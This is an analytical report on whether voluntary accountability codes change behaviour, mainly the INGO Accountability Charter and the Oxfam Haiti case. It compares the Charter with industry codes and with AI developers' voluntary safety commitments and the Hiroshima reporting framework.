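By early 2015 the Charter had begun to reduce the work of reporting. It let members with "a sufficient level of accountability" report in full only every second year, limited reports to 40 pages, and let members include the information in their ordinary annual reports. Everyone Crack interviewed welcomed the simplification.

These changes made reporting easier, but members still had to report, and some kept reporting for years. Greenpeace's report for 2018 was its eleventh, according to Accountable Now's *Greenpeace International Independent Review Panel Feedback* (2019).

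Accountable Now's *Updated Reporting Guidance* (2023), which members approved that May, went much further. Members still had to make a submission every year, but they now answered five core questions in no more than five pages altogether, and chose most of their other topics themselves. In the first year of a three-year cycle, a member wrote an action plan for improving its accountability, and in the next two years it reported on its progress. The panel graded the answers to the core questions from "fully met" to "not met", but commented on the action plans without grading them.

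The current questions, in Accountable Now's *Accountability Reports*, cover achievements, major changes, lessons from complaints, and accountability to staff and to the communities an organisation serves. None is specifically about donors' names, emissions or the make-up of the workforce, all of which were on the 2011 list. Members can still write a longer report.

Accountable Now said the new system was meant to "limit the reporting burden". The organisation listed 21 members in 2023, and four of them reported under the new system that year. The other 17 did not necessarily fail to report, since some may have used the old framework or had later deadlines. Accountable Now's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) names five organisations among those that sent reports or action plans that year, but gives no total.

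Around this time the traditional framework became optional. Accountable Now explained that members had found it poorly suited to their capacity and resources, and to the other reports they had to write. The panel can now review a member's existing documents, such as an annual report, a draft policy or an evaluation, instead of a new report.

This explanation is believable because staff at member organisations had made the same complaints in 2014. But Accountable Now also had a financial reason to ask less of its members, since it had a deficit and depended on their fees.

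It is hard to tell how much of the duty to report remains. Accountable Now's *Membership Policy* (2024) says that members are "required" to adopt the accountability commitments and pay their fees, but only that full members are "entitled" to have the panel review their reports. But a benefits table from Accountable Now marks action planning as "required", and the organisation's *Become a Member* describes full members as committed to "regular, transparent reporting", without specifying how often.

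The lighter system saves members work but makes them harder to compare. Traxler and colleagues could check every report against the same list, so they could see that 17 of 18 members had reported nothing on human rights. Such a check is much harder when members choose most of their own topics. And once reports are optional, outsiders can no longer treat a missing one as a broken promise.

Accountable Now has partly made up for this by doing some checks itself. In 2024 its staff searched members' websites for 18 kinds of information, including the latest accounts and the names of board members and senior managers. According to Accountable Now, members averaged 13.5 out of 18. This check requires no extra report and does not rely on members' self-assessments, but it shows only whether the information is there. Many members could have improved by publishing project evaluations or a list of their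 funders and partners. The 2006 Charter already required members to report their main sources of funding.

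## Did reporting change how members behaved?

Reporting seems to have changed members' policies, their complaints procedures and what they disclosed about their emissions. There is much less evidence that it changed how their staff treated people. Oxfam had been submitting accountability reports for about ten years when The Times published allegations in 2018 that Oxfam staff had sexually exploited people in Haiti.

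Members that improved after joining might have improved anyway, because donors were asking more of every large NGO. Good evidence would therefore compare the change in members with the change over the same years in similar organisations that did not join:

effect of joining = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

One way to estimate the effect of joining the Charter is to compare how much members changed with how much similar non-members changed over the same period. If members' scores on some test rose from 50 to 80 while those of similar non-members rose from 40 to 60, members would probably have gained 20 of their 30 points without the Charter, so the effect of joining would be 10 points. The two main studies of the Charter each provide only part of this comparison. Crack asked members what had changed, and a 2016 survey compared members with non-members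 at a single point in time.

### Changes that members credited to the Charter

Six of the sixteen NGO staff whom Crack interviewed in 2014 said that the panel's feedback had led to substantial improvements. One described an anonymous web-based system for whistleblowers that the organisation set up within two years of the panel's advice. The interviewee said that the organisation would probably have reviewed its anti-corruption policies at some point, but that the panel had made the matter urgent. This is believable partly because the interviewee claimed only that the Charter sped up a change that was likely anyway.

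The Charter prompted some members to set up complaints procedures, but many were slow to do so. Crack thought these procedures were perhaps the most significant example of the Charter's influence on its members. They were also its only minimum standard, in force by June 2012 (INGO Accountability Charter, 2012). Eighteen months later, in the INGO Accountability Charter's *Letter to the Members in this Review Round* (2013), the panel was "very concerned about rather slow progress by many Charter Members". It asked the board to consider a timetable and sanctions, and suggested giving members two years to comply, or three at most.

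Several members that did not work on the environment also took steps to reduce their carbon emissions. Interviewees partly credited Greenpeace with helping other members take the subject seriously. One interviewee from an aid organisation said the organisation might never have taken up environmental reporting without the Charter, because it always had other priorities.

Crack's example of a measured result is Oxfam International, which cut its emissions by 8.5% between 2010 and 2013. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because Oxfam started counting heating gas during those years and was about to adopt a new recording method. Its next report covered all its national organisations, and the panel noted an increase in emissions, which it considered well explained.

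Three interviewees, all from humanitarian or development organisations, doubted that the panel's feedback had led to meaningful change and suggested that the report could be seen as a bureaucratic exercise. One called the Charter "only a reporting tool" and said that real change depended on an organisation's culture. Hobbs, who had chaired the Charter's board, had similarly found that chief executives often accepted the case for accountability without being committed to it, or were committed when the staff just below them were not.

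Some interviewees said their organisations made changes because a reporting deadline was approaching. But two said they had learned more from meeting other members than from writing the report, and a scheme could arrange such meetings without requiring reports.

### What changed at Oxfam from 2011 to 2014

The panel often made the same request of Oxfam several years running, so its letters provide a rough check on whether reporting changed how Oxfam behaved, without relying on anyone's memory.

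In March 2011, after five Oxfam organisations had each sent a report, the INGO Accountability Charter (2011) suggested they consider a joint one. Its panel recommended this in 2012 and "strongly encouraged" it in 2013. The first joint report arrived in 2014, with full information from seven organisations that accounted for about three-quarters of Oxfam's income and spending. Oxfam International's *Accountability Report 2013* (2014) said that preparing the joint report had prompted Oxfam to develop common policies and procedures.

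Oxfam International made less progress on other requests. The panel pointed out in 2011 that Oxfam reported little about any form of diversity except gender, and repeated the point in December 2014. By then Oxfam had agreed a common policy on diversity and equal opportunities, but it had no statistics on characteristics such as disability or ethnicity. Oxfam had also promised to make anti-corruption training a standard part of induction in 2014, but after that year's report the panel still didn't know whether it had done so.

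The panel was thus better at changing Oxfam's reports and policies than at getting evidence of what its staff did. The 2014 report shows that some policies were far from reaching staff. A self-assessment the year before found that seven in ten of Oxfam's country programmes had no formal mechanism for feedback and complaints. Four in ten programme teams did not know which international standards or codes Oxfam had signed, so those codes could hardly have guided their work. Oxfam deserves credit for publishing these figures, and perhaps the Charter does too.

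### The 2016 survey of members and non-members

The Charter paid a consultancy, direct impact group, to find out whether its members were more accountable than other organisations. The resulting *Survey on the Excellence of CSO Accountability* (2016) compared 20 members with 20 non-members, chosen so that the two groups were similar in characteristics such as size, region, religious affiliation and type of work.

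The consultants searched each organisation's website, and its Charter report if it had one, for written policies in five areas, then looked for evidence that the organisation followed them. They also interviewed staff at 25 of the organisations and tested some systems by sending requests. The table gives the average percentage score for each group. The last row is a separate calculation based on the published scores.

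| Area | Policies: members | Policies: non-members | Practice: members | Practice: non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 70 | 38 | 95 | 71 |
| Participation | 81 | 40 | 69 | 28 |
| Responsible advocacy | 65 | 25 | 80 | 63 |
| Monitoring, evaluation and learning | 91 | 60 | 84 | 36 |
| Financial management | 82 | 16 | 76 | 61 |
| Average | 77.8 | 35.8 | 80.8 | 51.8 |

Members scored higher in every area, by an average of 42 points for policies and 29 for practice. The consultants concluded that the Charter "acts as a catalyst for accountability development".

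The scores do not establish that reporting changed how members behaved. The survey partly measured whether an organisation had written a Charter report. Members could earn points through these reports, which the Charter published online, but the consultants looked at reports written for other codes only if an organisation linked to them from its own website. The consultants acknowledged that the gap in financial policies, 82 against 16, arose mainly because members had to publish their policies in their Charter reports. Without that area, the average gap for policies falls from 42 points to 36. Charter reports could also raise members' scores in the other areas, for both policies and practice.

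The consultants also used the word "practice" loosely, since an organisation could do well on both practice and policies without anyone observing its work. Members scored slightly higher on practice than on policies, which would be surprising if practice were the harder test. In transparency, for example, many organisations lost points for having no written policy on sharing information but gained points for publishing their accounts and other documents.

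Members had another advantage. The consultants used interviews to fill gaps left by the web search, and they interviewed 15 of the 20 members but only 10 of the 20 non-members. The Charter also had an interest in the result, and the published survey includes a "Sign up now!" invitation to join the Charter.

The biggest problem is the lack of earlier scores. Organisations that were already well run may have been more likely to join, as club theory predicts. If members were already 30 points ahead on policies when they joined, the Charter can explain only 12 of the 42 points. Non-members were changing too. The consultants found that most of the organisations with systems for publishing federation-wide accounts, whether members or not, had set them up in the previous two or three years.

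The survey's best evidence that the Charter made a difference is about the environment, which the consultants covered only in interviews. Twelve of the 15 members said that the Charter had helped keep the subject on their agenda. Most members published their carbon emissions in their Charter reports, whereas none of the ten non-members interviewed published theirs. The most likely reason for this sharp difference is that the Charter asked members for the information. But the figures usually covered only an international secretariat or a few offices. Only five of the 15 members had an environmental policy, although the Charter's 2014 text required a written environmental management system.

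The consultants also wrote to all 40 organisations through their websites to ask about their complaints procedures, and only a handful replied. Half of the organisations were members of the Charter, which had required them to have a working complaints procedure. The consultants did not say how many replies came from members, but even if all of them did, most members must have failed to answer. Staff may have taken a question about complaints less seriously than a real complaint, but this was one of the few tests that did not depend on what organisations had published or told the interviewers.

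When the consultants asked what had driven improvements, interviewees most often cited donor requirements. They also mentioned the Charter, especially the panel's feedback, but changes made because of the Charter took longer than those made to satisfy donors. Pressure from the people the organisations served was negligible. This finding deserves more weight than the scores because it was unwelcome to the client that paid for the survey.

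If donors were the main influence, membership should have made the least difference where donors already demanded a lot. This fits financial management, where members led non-members by only 15 points on practice, but not monitoring and evaluation, where they led by 48 even though large donors also cared about it. Perhaps the Charter helped more with monitoring and evaluation, or its members had been better at it from the start.

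### Oxfam in Haiti

The Haiti case is a harder test because the organisation involved had something to hide. Oxfam GB, the British member of the Oxfam federation, sent staff to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. In 2011 it held an internal inquiry into allegations of sexual exploitation and bullying by senior staff. It dismissed four people and three others resigned, according to Devex's *Oxfam safeguarding failings laid bare*.

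The wider public learned of the allegations from The Times in February 2018 (Carolei 2018, *How is Oxfam being held accountable over the Haiti scandal?*). According to a letter in the UK Parliament's *Sexual exploitation and abuse in the aid sector*, Oxfam had never told Britain's aid ministry that the misconduct was sexual, and had assured it that no beneficiaries were involved. After an 18-month investigation, the Charity Commission had the impression that "a desire to protect Oxfam GB's reputation" had influenced how the charity handled the case.

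The Charter's panel, meanwhile, had repeatedly praised Oxfam:

- In March 2011 it held up Oxfam GB's answer on complaints as good practice for other members.
- In December 2011 the INGO Accountability Charter (2011) called Oxfam GB's next report "very good". The secretariat noted that the report did not explain how Oxfam GB assessed complaints or decided what to do about them. It covered the year to March 2011, so the Haiti inquiry may not have begun by then.
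- For 2011–12, the reporting year that included most of 2011, the panel's table of Oxfam's progress marks Oxfam GB's answer on complaints "Fully addressed" and "Good Practice" because it gave statistics on the types of complaints received. The entry does not mention Haiti or sexual misconduct.
- In December 2013 the panel credited Oxfam International with "an active culture of inviting feedback and complaints".
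- In December 2014 it noted that 70% of Oxfam's programmes had no formal complaints mechanism. In the same letter, the INGO Accountability Charter commended Oxfam's "very high level of transparency and accountability" and let it report in full only every second year.

In its 2013 and 2014 letters, the panel never mentions sexual misconduct in its comments on individual indicators. Oxfam's reports may still have covered it, since Oxfam International (2019) later described its data on complaints and safeguarding (protecting people from abuse and exploitation) as expanding on information from earlier reports. But the Charter's template had no direct question on the subject. The 2014 version had two indicators on corruption and none specifically on sexual exploitation, so members would most naturally have reported it under the general question about complaints.

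The panel relied on what members wrote, so it would be unfair to blame it for failing to discover what had happened. Oxfam had also not been frank with a government ministry that funded it. When the story broke, even the Charity Commission, which has legal powers, said it was concerned that Oxfam had not fully disclosed the incidents.

The panel also found a real weakness in Oxfam's complaints handling, which the INGO Accountability Charter's *Improvement Analysis* (2014) included in a short list of things to fix. Oxfam was planning a common complaints policy by March 2015, and the panel wanted to know whether it would work throughout the federation. Asking for fewer full reports at the same time is hard to defend. Better complaints procedures might have brought other cases to light, but they would have solved only part of the problem. In Haiti, Oxfam GB had learned of the allegations and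 investigated them. It then chose not to tell outsiders everything it knew, and nothing in the reporting process could detect that.

After the revelations, the panel agreed to postpone Oxfam's next full report from November 2018 to April 2019, which gave Oxfam time to include its response, according to Oxfam International's *Oxfam Accountability Report Opening Statement* (2019). In that report, Oxfam admitted "critical mistakes in Haiti in 2011" and said it had failed to properly prevent and investigate sexual misconduct by some of its staff. The Charter therefore obtained a candid account, but more than a year after the newspaper published its own.

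The panel made recommendations in July 2019, and Oxfam International answered them in its *Interim Report to Accountable Now Independent Review Panel* (2020). Oxfam was still a member in March 2021, when its *Acknowledgment of Feedback from the Independent Review Panel* (2021) thanked the panel for its "critical reflection on where we can do better". There was a reasonable case for keeping Oxfam in the scheme, since expulsion would have ended the panel's influence over it when it had the most to fix.

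The stronger pressure on Oxfam came from outside the Charter. In June 2019 the Charity Commission used its powers under the Charities Act to order Oxfam GB to produce an action plan. The deadline for completing all the actions was 31 March 2020 (GCPS Consulting, 2020), and the regulator also required regular progress updates (Charity Commission, *Charity inquiry follow-up*). Oxfam had already set up an independent commission in February 2018 to review culture and safeguarding across the federation. It also put plans for possible new affiliates in Senegal, Tanzania and Indonesia on hold, partly because the crisis had cost it money.

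This is one notorious case, so it cannot show how often members concealed serious misconduct. But Oxfam was among the members the panel praised most. If the panel could not warn readers about Oxfam through its letters, a good letter to a less prominent member was weak evidence that nothing was seriously wrong there.

### Complaints and expulsions

It is unclear whether the Charter ever expelled a member or upheld a complaint against one. Hobbs said in 2014 that it excluded members that did not perform. Crack wrote in 2017 that the Charter could expel members but gave no example. Accountable Now's annual report for 2016 lists no complaints against members, and the only departure it mentions, HelpAge's, was voluntary.

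The panel's request for sanctions in December 2013 suggests that discipline was weak at the time, although there may have been an expulsion or a successful complaint. Many members had been slow to set up the required complaints procedure, and the board still had no timetable for penalising them. A person with a grievance against one of those members might have had no proper procedure to use before turning to the panel.

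Any discipline was also hard for outsiders to see. A donor reading the Charter's minutes and annual reports could not have told whether the organizations whose membership ended after 2012 had resigned over the fees or been expelled for breaking the rules.

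## Have other voluntary reporting codes done better?

Several voluntary codes have attracted many more members than the Charter, and some have enforced their reporting rules more strictly. Few have evidence that joining changed how members behaved. The clearest benefit is in the American chemical industry, where companies that followed the Responsible Care code had fewer accidents but cut their toxic emissions no faster than other companies.

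| Code | Uptake | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter | 25 members at the end of 2016 | Yearly report, read by an outside panel | Expulsion, with no confirmed case |
| Responsible Care (US) | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms in the 1990s | Yearly self-assessment, with outside audits from 2005 | Expulsion from the trade association, unused by 2000 |
| UN Global Compact | 11,529 reports in 2025 | Yearly progress report, which nobody checks | Removal for failing to report |
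| Global Network Initiative | 3 companies in 2008, about a dozen in 2018 | Periodic assessment by outsiders | A public finding of non-compliance |
| Core Humanitarian Standard | 280 Alliance members at the end of 2025 | Self-assessment or an outside audit | Some donors may withhold money |
| International Aid Transparency Initiative | Over 1,000 publishers by 2019 | Spending data in a common format | Some governments may withhold grants |

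### Responsible Care

Since 1987, American law has required chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners follow Responsible Care. Researchers therefore have emissions figures for both members and non-members from before and after the code began. The studies of the Charter had no comparable figures. King and Lenox used the emissions data in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to test whether the code had made companies cleaner.

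The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the code in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every company in the association had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code specified which processes companies had to have but let them choose their own targets, so a company could have met the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

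King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would be expected to emit that year:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

improvement = relative emissions this year − relative emissions next year

Suppose a plant emits 130 units when similar plants would emit 100, and 115 the next year when similar plants would emit 90. Its relative emissions fall from 30 to 25, an improvement of 5. Its actual emissions fell by 15, but 10 of those units reflect a fall across the whole sector. (King and Lenox also standardised these scores and averaged them across each company's plants.)

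The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more for their size and sector. This fits poorly with club theory, which expects a code to attract careful companies. But it makes sense if a code without penalties mainly protects companies that expect criticism, as the Charter seems to have done for famous INGOs.

In some of King and Lenox's models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that members improved no faster. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

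The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at members before and after 1989 could have concluded that the code was a large success. The industry's current figures have the same problem. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports a 24% fall in the most serious process safety incidents among its members since 2017, but gives no figure for non-members.

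Responsible Care did protect the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and that this harm fell after Responsible Care began. Members could therefore benefit from the code without reducing their emissions any faster.

### Did outside audits help?

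In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory, which was close to what Legrain had wanted for the Charter. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013).

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

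These results correct a more hopeful account in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014), an article on the UN Global Compact. It cited an unpublished paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado as evidence that members had begun to pollute less than non-members once outside monitoring started. By December 2013 a new draft of that paper reported no significant effect, and so did the published version.

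One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can have a good system for setting targets and still set easy ones. Also, by 2002, government rules covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care had originally required, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of them too.

Accidents in the code's early years are the main exception. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before outside certification. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead compared members' plants with similar plants outside the code, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about a 15% reduction from the same starting rate.

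The larger estimate relies on regulatory pressure over pollution, which pushed some firms to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assumed that this pressure did not affect accidents in any other way. If it also made managers more careful about safety, the estimate is too high. The smaller estimate is less affected by this problem but could miss differences between plants that the data did not record. Even so, both estimates suggest that joining reduced accidents, and the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

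### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company sends a letter of commitment from its chief executive. It must then publish a progress report every year, but the Compact does not verify the reports. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said that the entry barrier was "intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others.

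Unlike the Charter, the UN Global Compact has removed many members for not reporting. It removed the first 394 companies in January 2008, according to CSRwire. Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014* reports that 372 of that year's expulsions came in the second half, about a tenth of the companies due to report. By May 2024 the Compact's *Delisted Participants* showed 16,027 removals for failing to report, including those of some universities and other bodies that are not companies.

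The UN Global Compact's rules have also become stricter. At first, a company could stay in for four years after joining without reporting. Now, a company that misses the July deadline is publicly marked "non-communicating" and has until the end of December to submit its report. In August 2026 the Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* listed 4,911 names. Participants had submitted 11,529 reports the previous year, according to the UN Global Compact Network Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Facts & Figures from the 2025 CoP*. If a similar number reported in 2026, very roughly three in ten had missed the deadline.

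Strict enforcement of the duty to report does not seem to have made members behave better. Berliner and Prakash followed nearly 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010, using several methods to account for differences between firms that chose to join and those that didn't. Members did worse than non-members on the human rights and environmental measures that were most important and most expensive to improve, and did better only on superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members were benefiting from the UN's goodwill without making costly changes.

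Defenders of the Compact argue that companies gradually absorb its principles by discussing them with their peers. Berliner and Prakash studied American firms, so they cannot rule this out for the small companies elsewhere that make up much of the membership. But they point out that the United States had an active local network, which is where members should improve if the theory is right. Most of their data also comes from the years when the reporting rules were loosest.

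The reports may be more useful for small companies. Among the small and medium-sized participants in Switzerland and Liechtenstein, 42% did no other sustainability reporting, so without the Compact they might have reported nothing.

### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) sets rules for how technology companies respond when governments ask them to censor content or hand over users' data. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in October 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, after the three companies drew fierce criticism for their work in China. Facebook joined in 2013, and seven telecommunications companies, including Vodafone, Orange and Telefónica, joined in 2017.

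Apple, Amazon and Twitter stayed out during its first decade. So did Cisco, which Congress had questioned about China in 2006 alongside the three founders. Public criticism may have persuaded some companies to join, but their membership did not oblige their rivals to follow.

GNI's assessors can see more than the Charter's panel did, including a company's internal procedures and how it handled particular government requests. GNI's board, on which companies sit with the other founding groups, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles, but the public gets only a summary.

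Even this access has limits. In July 2016 the board found Yahoo compliant. That October, Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming emails for American intelligence. Secrecy laws can stop a company from telling an assessor about a surveillance order, so the assessor may not have been at fault. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had left GNI in 2013 because of these restrictions. As with Oxfam in Haiti, outsiders could not learn from a favourable assessment about conduct that the assessors had not seen.

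### Codes that funders back

The Core Humanitarian Standard, a set of commitments to people affected by crises, has the donor support that the Charter lacked. According to the CHS Alliance's *Accountability in Action*, 12 donors require or formally request its use, and 15 more donors and other bodies recognise it. Britain's foreign ministry has simplified its checks on certified organisations, and Sweden's aid agency offers to pay up to 80% of its partners' certification costs.

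This support probably explains part of the difference in uptake. The Alliance kept growing in 2025 despite what it called the sharpest contraction in aid funding in decades. An organisation cutting its budget has good reason to drop a membership that brings in no money and to keep one that might help it win a grant.

But the two codes also drew their members from different groups. The Alliance admits the national and local organisations that the Charter mostly excluded, and by the end of 2025 they made up 60% of its members. Many of its international members are aid agencies that depend on large institutional donors, whereas the Charter was also meant for campaigners such as Greenpeace, which would gain little from a simpler government check.

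Donors' influence also looks weaker given the forms of verification that members chose. By December 2025, 194 organisations had completed some form of verification against the standard. Of these, 112 had only assessed themselves, 35 had an independent verification, and 47 had full certification, the option that the British and Swedish governments reward. If donor demand were the main reason for joining, more organisations would probably have chosen certification, unless its cost put them off even with a subsidy.

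Wider eligibility therefore seems to explain more than half of the Alliance's membership, and donors probably explain some of the rest. Oxfam joined both codes, so they were not serving entirely separate groups. A better test of donors' influence would compare when organisations joined with when their own donors began asking for the standard.

The Alliance publishes little evidence on whether the standard itself changes conduct. It has more evidence for a narrower scheme, run jointly with another aid network, in which employers tell each other about past misconduct by job applicants. The 382 organisations taking part checked more than 29,000 recruitments in 2025, and they have rejected 677 applications since the scheme began. Nobody can know how many of those applicants would have abused someone, but the recruiting employer asks a former employer a specific question and can act on the answer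 immediately.

The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), launched in 2008, is a format for publishing data on aid projects and spending. The British and Dutch governments later made publication a condition of many of their grants to NGOs, so publishing was no longer really voluntary for NGOs that depended on those grants.

NGOs seem to publish less data to the IATI standard when the promise to do so is their own. Under the Charter for Change, a separate code, INGOs promised to pass at least 25% of their humanitarian funding to national and local groups by 2020, and to publish the figures to the IATI standard. Charter for Change's *From commitments to action* reports that signatories passed on 23.3% in 2020, up from 18.4% in 2016, although different organisations reported in different years. Only 29% of signatories had published such data through IATI, even partially, and about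 half had not done so at all.

The funding target was easier to check than most of what Charter members promised, because it had a number and a date. An outsider could see that the signatories as a group had narrowly missed it. But the report does not name the organisations behind the results, so a donor could not tell which ones had fallen short. It also does not separate signatories whose donors required IATI data from the others, so it offers only suggestive evidence about the effect of donors' rules.

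### Why global codes tend to be weaker

The Charter's light enforcement was typical of codes like it. *Regulation by Reputation* (Tremblay Boire, Gugerty and Prakash, 2016) analysed 224 accountability clubs for nonprofits. Clubs with members around the world were less likely to monitor and punish their members than clubs confined to one country, and clubs in the wealthy countries of the OECD were less likely to do so than clubs elsewhere. Older clubs, clubs focused on fundraising and clubs that offered certification were more likely to have strict rules.

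Tremblay Boire and colleagues note that monitoring makes membership more expensive. It probably costs most when members work in dozens of countries under different laws. Members of a national fundraising code compete for the same donors, and a well-known seal may influence where those donors give. But members of a global code may have few donors in common, in which case each would pay for strict enforcement without gaining much from it.

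The relationship could also run the other way. Weak rules may allow a code to become global, because organisations in many countries can more easily accept a code with weak penalties. The Charter's founders worked in very different fields, and some might not have signed a stricter text.

Older clubs tend to be stricter, perhaps because clubs add rules as they mature or because lax ones close. The Charter added a review panel and a complaints procedure in its first decade, but it departed from this pattern when it later loosened its reporting rules.

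### When someone acts on the reports

American nuclear power companies have a code that seems to have worked better. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Twice the institute gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Members knew that a bad assessment could lead to a penalty from outside the industry.

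The nuclear industry was also unusual because it had few companies and government regulation limited competition between them. A company that spent more on safety therefore had less reason to fear losing business to a careless rival. King and Lenox suggest that codes need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or NGOs.

The other cases mostly fit this view. Codes can attract many members by requiring little, as the Compact did, or by controlling access to something organisations want, such as a grant or a place in a trade association. They can get more reports by removing members that fail to submit them. But members have little reason to make expensive changes unless someone with power over them reads and responds to their reports.

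Responsible Care reduced accidents even though the association had expelled no members and outside audits had not begun. This is probably because accidents are expensive for the company that has them, so managers had good reason to use other members' advice on preventing them. They had less reason to cut routine emissions, since much of the harm fell on other people. Some Charter members improved their whistleblowing systems and complaints procedures after advice from the panel, perhaps for similar reasons.

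The evidence on audits is mixed. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard with outside certification. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than others, but a third study found no such link. The chemical industry had modelled its own certification on ISO 14001, so similar audits may have worked under that standard but made no measurable difference in the industry's scheme.

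## Have AI developers signed comparable commitments?

AI developers have signed several sets of voluntary commitments since 2023, and they signed much faster than INGOs joined the Charter. Most of these commitments only loosely require public reporting. The closest match to the Charter is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. By 19 November 2026, 44 organisations had published at least one report under it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI.

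| Commitment | Who asked | Who signed, and how fast | Notable absentees | Repeated public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter, 2006 | INGO leaders themselves | 11 at adoption, 25 after ten years | Médecins Sans Frontières | Every year |
| White House, 2023 | US government | 7 on the first day, 15 within two months | xAI | With each significant new model |
| Seoul, 2024 | British and South Korean governments | 16 at the summit, 20 within a year | DeepSeek, Alibaba | No fixed schedule |
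| Hiroshima reports, 2025 | G7 governments | 13 pledges at launch, 19 reports within three months | Meta, xAI | Every year |
| EU code, 2025 | European Commission | 26 within about three weeks | Meta | Summaries, only where needed |

### The White House, Seoul and New Delhi

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set of commitments, which the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outsiders, and to protect the models from theft. They also promised to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model they release, which developers now usually do in a system card. These reports are mostly about the model, whereas a Charter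 report was about the organisation.

No company publicly refused to sign, but the White House had chosen which companies to invite. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had announced its existence only nine days earlier. The signatories expected regulation to follow and intended their commitments to last until it covered substantially the same issues.

The British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, among them xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, and four more had joined by early 2025. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This deadline was firmer than anything in the Charter, whose members could apply it "progressively". The companies also promised to tell the public how they were applying their frameworks, but they set no schedule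 and could withhold sensitive commercial information. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, but in December 2024 both were among 17 Chinese companies that signed similar commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance.

At the India summit in February 2026, leading international developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam adopted the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Neither promise requires a company to report on its own conduct, so these commitments have little in common with the Charter.

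### The EU code

Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. By 1 August, 26 companies had signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many small European firms. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

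Signatories with the most powerful models must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and keep it up to date. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that would help people assess or reduce the risks. The main reader is therefore a regulator that can impose fines. Anyone could download the Charter's reports, but they had no such regulator as a reader.

### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

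In December 2023, G7 ministers adopted a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI, such as assessing risks and reporting publicly on their systems. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to develop a way to monitor who applied the code. The OECD piloted a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and launched it in February 2025.

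The first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The first two sections covered how an organisation identifies risks and how it manages them. The others covered what it publishes about its systems, its governance and handling of incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, its safety research, and its efforts to spread the benefits of AI. Organisations could choose how much to write and whether to describe the whole company or particular models. The paper lists a 60-page report from Microsoft and a 10-page one from Anthropic.

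Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, keeps the seven themes. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations claim to follow a practice and see how they say they do it. It also distinguishes companies that build models from those that build applications or only use them.

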